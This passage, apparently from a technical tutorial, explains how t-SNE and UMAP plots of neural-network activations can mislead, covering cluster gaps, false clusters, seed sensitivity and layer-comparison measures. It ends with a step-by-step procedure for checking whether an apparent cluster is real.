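The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. Suppose σ is 1 for a point, and two other clusters are at distances of 10 and 50 from it. Before normalisation, the point's similarity to the nearer cluster is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², and its similarity to the further one is smaller still. Both are effectively zero, so the loss does almost nothing to make t-SNE place one cluster further away than the other.

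The Distill article "How to Use t-SNE Effectively" tested whether t-SNE plots preserve the distances between clusters, using three clusters of 50 points with one pair five times as far apart as another. The clusters looked equally spaced at low perplexities, but the spacing was about right at a perplexity of 50. Each point has only 49 others in its cluster, so a perplexity of 50 forces t-SNE to count some points outside the cluster as neighbours. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tried, up to 100, gave a good result. Matching the perplexity to the cluster size can help, but real clusters differ in size and t-SNE uses one perplexity for the whole plot.

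*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpreted the distances between clusters in these plots even when the method doesn't preserve them. The axes can also confuse readers. The plot can be rotated freely and neither axis has a meaning of its own, so de Bodt and colleagues recommend removing tick marks and labels such as "t-SNE 1".

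Density is misleading for the same reason as size. Chari and Pachter compared cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus by drawing density contours on the plots. Some groups of cells seemed to exist in only one condition, but blended into overlapping contours when the researchers changed the number of neighbours. Points drawn later can also hide those beneath them, so in a crowded plot, a cluster that looks like a single class may contain many points from another. Drawing the points in random order reduces this problem.

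### False clusters and missing clusters

t-SNE can make random data look clustered. The Distill article "How to Use t-SNE Effectively" plots 500 points drawn from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot seems to show clear clusters, because t-SNE considers only about two neighbours for each point and groups points that are close by chance into tight clumps. At a perplexity of 30, the points spread out fairly evenly, which suits this cloud because most of its points are at a similar distance from the centre.

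The opposite problem is a plot that doesn't show groups the researcher expected. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate two possible causes. Either the groups are already mixed in the graph of neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP builds from the activations, or the graph separates them and the two-dimensional layout fails to show it. They calculate two numbers for each point:

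- Precision is the total weight of its links to points with the same label, divided by the total weight of all its links.
- Recall is based on the share of all points with the same label that it has links to.

If precision is low, the graph mixes the labels, and we can't expect the layout to separate them. If precision and recall are both high but the groups overlap on the plane, the layout probably caused the overlap. Both measures matter because using more neighbours tends to raise recall and lower precision.

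The layer may encode the property even if the graph mixes the labels, because a linear probe can find differences that barely affect which inputs are neighbours.

### Broken continua

Both methods can also split continuous data into separate islands. A Swiss roll is a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, so in principle it can be unrolled onto a plane without a break. When Chari and Pachter plotted one with UMAP, no setting recovered the sheet, and some settings produced distinct islands.

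t-SNE and UMAP can also split continuous real data into separate clusters. de Bodt and colleagues plotted 20,300 cells from lab-grown primate brain tissue at ages from 0 to 120 days. Methods designed for continuous structure showed the cells' gradual development, but UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters. In their plots of human genetic data, someone with parents from different continents could appear inside one cluster instead of between two. This matters for hidden layers because properties such as an object's angle vary continuously.

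A small break can grow during the optimisation. Where a continuous path has few inputs, few links hold the two sides together, and repulsion can push them apart. t-SNE may also get stuck in a poor arrangement. A Distill article shows five t-SNE runs at a perplexity of 2 on points along a knotted loop. Two runs produced a circle, which correctly shows that the loop is continuous, and the other three broke the loop in different ways. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs gave the same picture apart from rotation or reflection.

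A break that moves from run to run is probably an artefact, but one that stays may be too, because every run uses the same graph of neighbours. *EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025) gives each link in this graph a curvature, which is 1 if its two ends have the same neighbours and can be as low as −2 if their neighbourhoods are completely separate. It then defines a distance between inputs that favours paths through well-connected regions. If two islands are close by this distance, the gap between them in a plot is suspect.

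### Changes with the seed and settings

A program generates its random choices from a number called the random seed, and changing the seed can rearrange a plot without affecting the clusters. *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026) tested a variant of t-SNE on cells from a lupus dataset with three seeds. With random starting positions, the main clusters remained recognisable but their relative positions changed. Across the paper's seven datasets, the quality scores barely depended on how the starting positions were chosen, so a good average score is not evidence that the arrangement of the clusters is stable.

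Fixing the seed doesn't always make a plot repeatable. *ScaleMAP* (2026) points out that UMAP programs usually run calculations in parallel, and that differences in their timing can change the result. *ibUMAP* (2026) warns that a clustering program applied to the plots may divide the points differently from run to run, even when the overall layout looks much the same.

Outliers can also affect a plot. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), a plot of data on the worm *C. elegans* showed two main clusters, but they seemed to depend on outliers. The paper also plotted random resamples of a dataset. Distances varied much more between resamples in UMAP plots than in t-SNE plots, although the two methods had similar average scores for avoiding false neighbours.

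Some odd shapes in t-SNE plots come from stopping the optimisation too early. "How to Use t-SNE Effectively", an article in Distill, shows runs stopped after 10 to 120 steps, in which clusters looked like lines or single points. These shapes disappeared when the optimisation ran until the layout settled.

### Comparing layers

When each layer is plotted separately, a cluster's position can change from one plot to the next even if the activations don't. Plotting a single layer twice from random starts shows how much of this movement to expect.

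How well colours mix in a plot is not a reliable guide to mixing in the full space either. Chari and Pachter used two programs to combine two sets of pancreas cells. Both programs mixed the sets to a similar degree in the full space, but in the UMAP plots one combination looked well mixed and the other unmixed. Plots of two layers could mislead in the same way.

Projecting every layer onto the same two directions makes positions comparable across layers. This requires layers of the same width whose units correspond, as they roughly do in the residual stream of a transformer. In an ordinary chain of layers, the seventh unit of one layer usually does not correspond to the seventh unit of the next.

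If there are no shared directions, the researcher can align the plots. Let a_i and b_i be the positions of input i in two plots, each centred on its average. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises

Σ ‖R a_i − b_i‖².

The rotation that best aligns two plots can be computed exactly, and the remaining differences show which inputs have moved relative to the others. This works better for PCA than for t-SNE, because rotating a plot can't correct for clusters that have swapped places by chance.

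Neighbour overlap doesn't require a plot. It is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours in layer A that are also among its k nearest in layer B:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

The two layers can have different widths, and rotating or rescaling either one does not change the overlap. If the neighbours were unrelated, the expected overlap for k neighbours among n inputs would be k/(n − 1), or about 0.2 per cent when k = 10 and n = 5,000.

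Representational similarity compares all pairs of inputs, including distant ones. One version lists the distance between every pair in each layer and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. Another, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the activations directly. If X and Y contain the two layers' activations, with one row per input and each column centred on zero, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

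where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the layers differ only by rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no weighted sum of one layer's units correlates with any weighted sum of the other's.

Neighbour overlap and the rank correlation depend only on the order of the distances, so a dataset and its impostor would match perfectly on both measures, even though the clusters are distinct in one and barely exist in the other. Anyone using these measures to compare layers should also measure separation within each layer, with a silhouette score or a probe.

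If the inputs are labelled, you can also compare groups instead of positions. *A General Framework for Comparing Embedding Visualizations Across Class-Label Hierarchies* links separate plots through their class labels. One of its views highlights differences in group size between datasets, and a participant in its user tests used this view to notice that giraffes and elephants were more common in pictures without people.

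### The dispute over single-cell plots

A strong criticism of these plots comes from single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Chari and Pachter argue that two-dimensional plots distort such data so badly that the plots are counterproductive even for exploration. For each cell, they compared the 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with the 30 nearest in the plot. The average Jaccard distance, which is the share of the combined neighbours that don't appear in both sets, was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, the two sets share about 14 of their 30 neighbours.

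They also wrote a program, Picasso, that forces data into any chosen shape, such as an elephant. They measured how well each plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. By these measures, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. They argue that if an arbitrary shape is equally faithful to the data, the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots shouldn't be trusted.

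Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both depend on distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added measures based on neighbours and clusters:

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| How often neighbours in the plot have the same cell type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Share of the 10 nearest neighbours preserved | 15–40% | Below 5% |

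This convincingly answers the claim that t-SNE and UMAP are as arbitrary as an elephant. It doesn't rebut the finding that they preserved fewer than 40 per cent of exact neighbours. A cell's neighbours in the plot are usually of the same type, but most are not its nearest neighbours in the data.

The cell types are a weakness in the evidence because the original studies found them by clustering. Chari and Pachter point out that common software passes the same graph of neighbours to both the clustering program and the plotting program, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Because the labels could bias their comparison, Lause and colleagues repeated it on simulated data with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types. But the simulated types were distinct by design, so the test can't show how often the methods produce false clusters in continuous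 data.

The silhouette scores were much higher in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances between cells in the full gene space are a poor guide, and that preserving them may be undesirable. Bergam and colleagues' result suggests a less favourable explanation, that the plots exaggerate weak clusters. Both could be true, because ignoring a constant amount of noise makes real groups easier to see and also hides how faint they are.

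The two sides disagree less about practice than their papers' titles suggest. Both say that the plots distort distances and that nobody should use them for further calculations, but they differ on whether the plots are still useful for suggesting hypotheses. That use is easier to defend when the researcher then tests the hypothesis in the full data.

de Bodt and colleagues take this position in their 2025 review, which grew out of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. The authors include Kobak and McInnes, so they are not neutral about t-SNE and UMAP. They advise researchers to:

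- look at several methods, and vary settings such as perplexity while leaving the technical optimisation settings at their defaults;
- do any clustering, classification or regression in a higher-dimensional space;
- report the software version, the settings and a measure of quality, such as the share of neighbours preserved;
- disclose which other methods and settings they tried.

In a comparison of six methods on four datasets, t-SNE preserved the most near neighbours, while PCA and a method designed to preserve distances did best on overall distances.

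### A checking procedure

Suppose a t-SNE plot of an animal-or-vehicle classifier's last hidden layer shows a small, separate cluster of animal photographs. The following checks can help you decide whether the cluster reflects a real latent variable.

1. Repeat the plot with several seeds, perplexities and random subsets of the photographs, and check whether the same photographs stay together. The position of the island doesn't matter. Some runs should start from random positions, because a PCA start can make the runs look alike whatever the seed. It's also worth removing obvious outliers to see if the island survives.

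2. Plot structureless data of the same size. One way is to draw as many random points as there are animal photographs from a single Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as their activations, and to use the same settings. If similar islands appear, the original island is not evidence of a subclass. If they don't, the activations might still lie along a curve that t-SNE has broken. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* automates a related check and uses it to choose settings. However, *MEDAL* (2026) found that scDEED's choice changed with the random seed, so a single run of the check isn't enough either.

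3. Measure how well the plot preserves neighbours, both overall and for the island. With 5,000 photographs, preserving 15 per cent of the 10 nearest neighbours is about 75 times better than chance, but most of the neighbours are still wrong. A more direct test is to find each island photograph's nearest neighbours in the full layer and count how many are also in the island.

4. Cluster the activations in the original space, and see whether a similar group appears. Clustering the points on the plane would only repeat the plot's mistakes. Yang and colleagues' cluster-then-probe test and GEORGE both clustered reduced data, but their authors could compare the results with known subclasses. Agreement in the original space is encouraging but not independent, because t-SNE uses the same distances. A failure doesn't rule out a subclass either.

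5. Test the idea on held-out labels. After looking at the island, the researcher might suspect that it contains animals photographed at night. Someone who hasn't seen the plot should then label new photographs as day or night. A linear probe fitted to some of these can be tested on the rest, with the usual untrained baseline and random-label control. The photographs that suggested the idea can't also confirm it, because the researcher chose the description to fit them. If the claim is about this kind of classifier in general, the test should include networks trained from other random starts.
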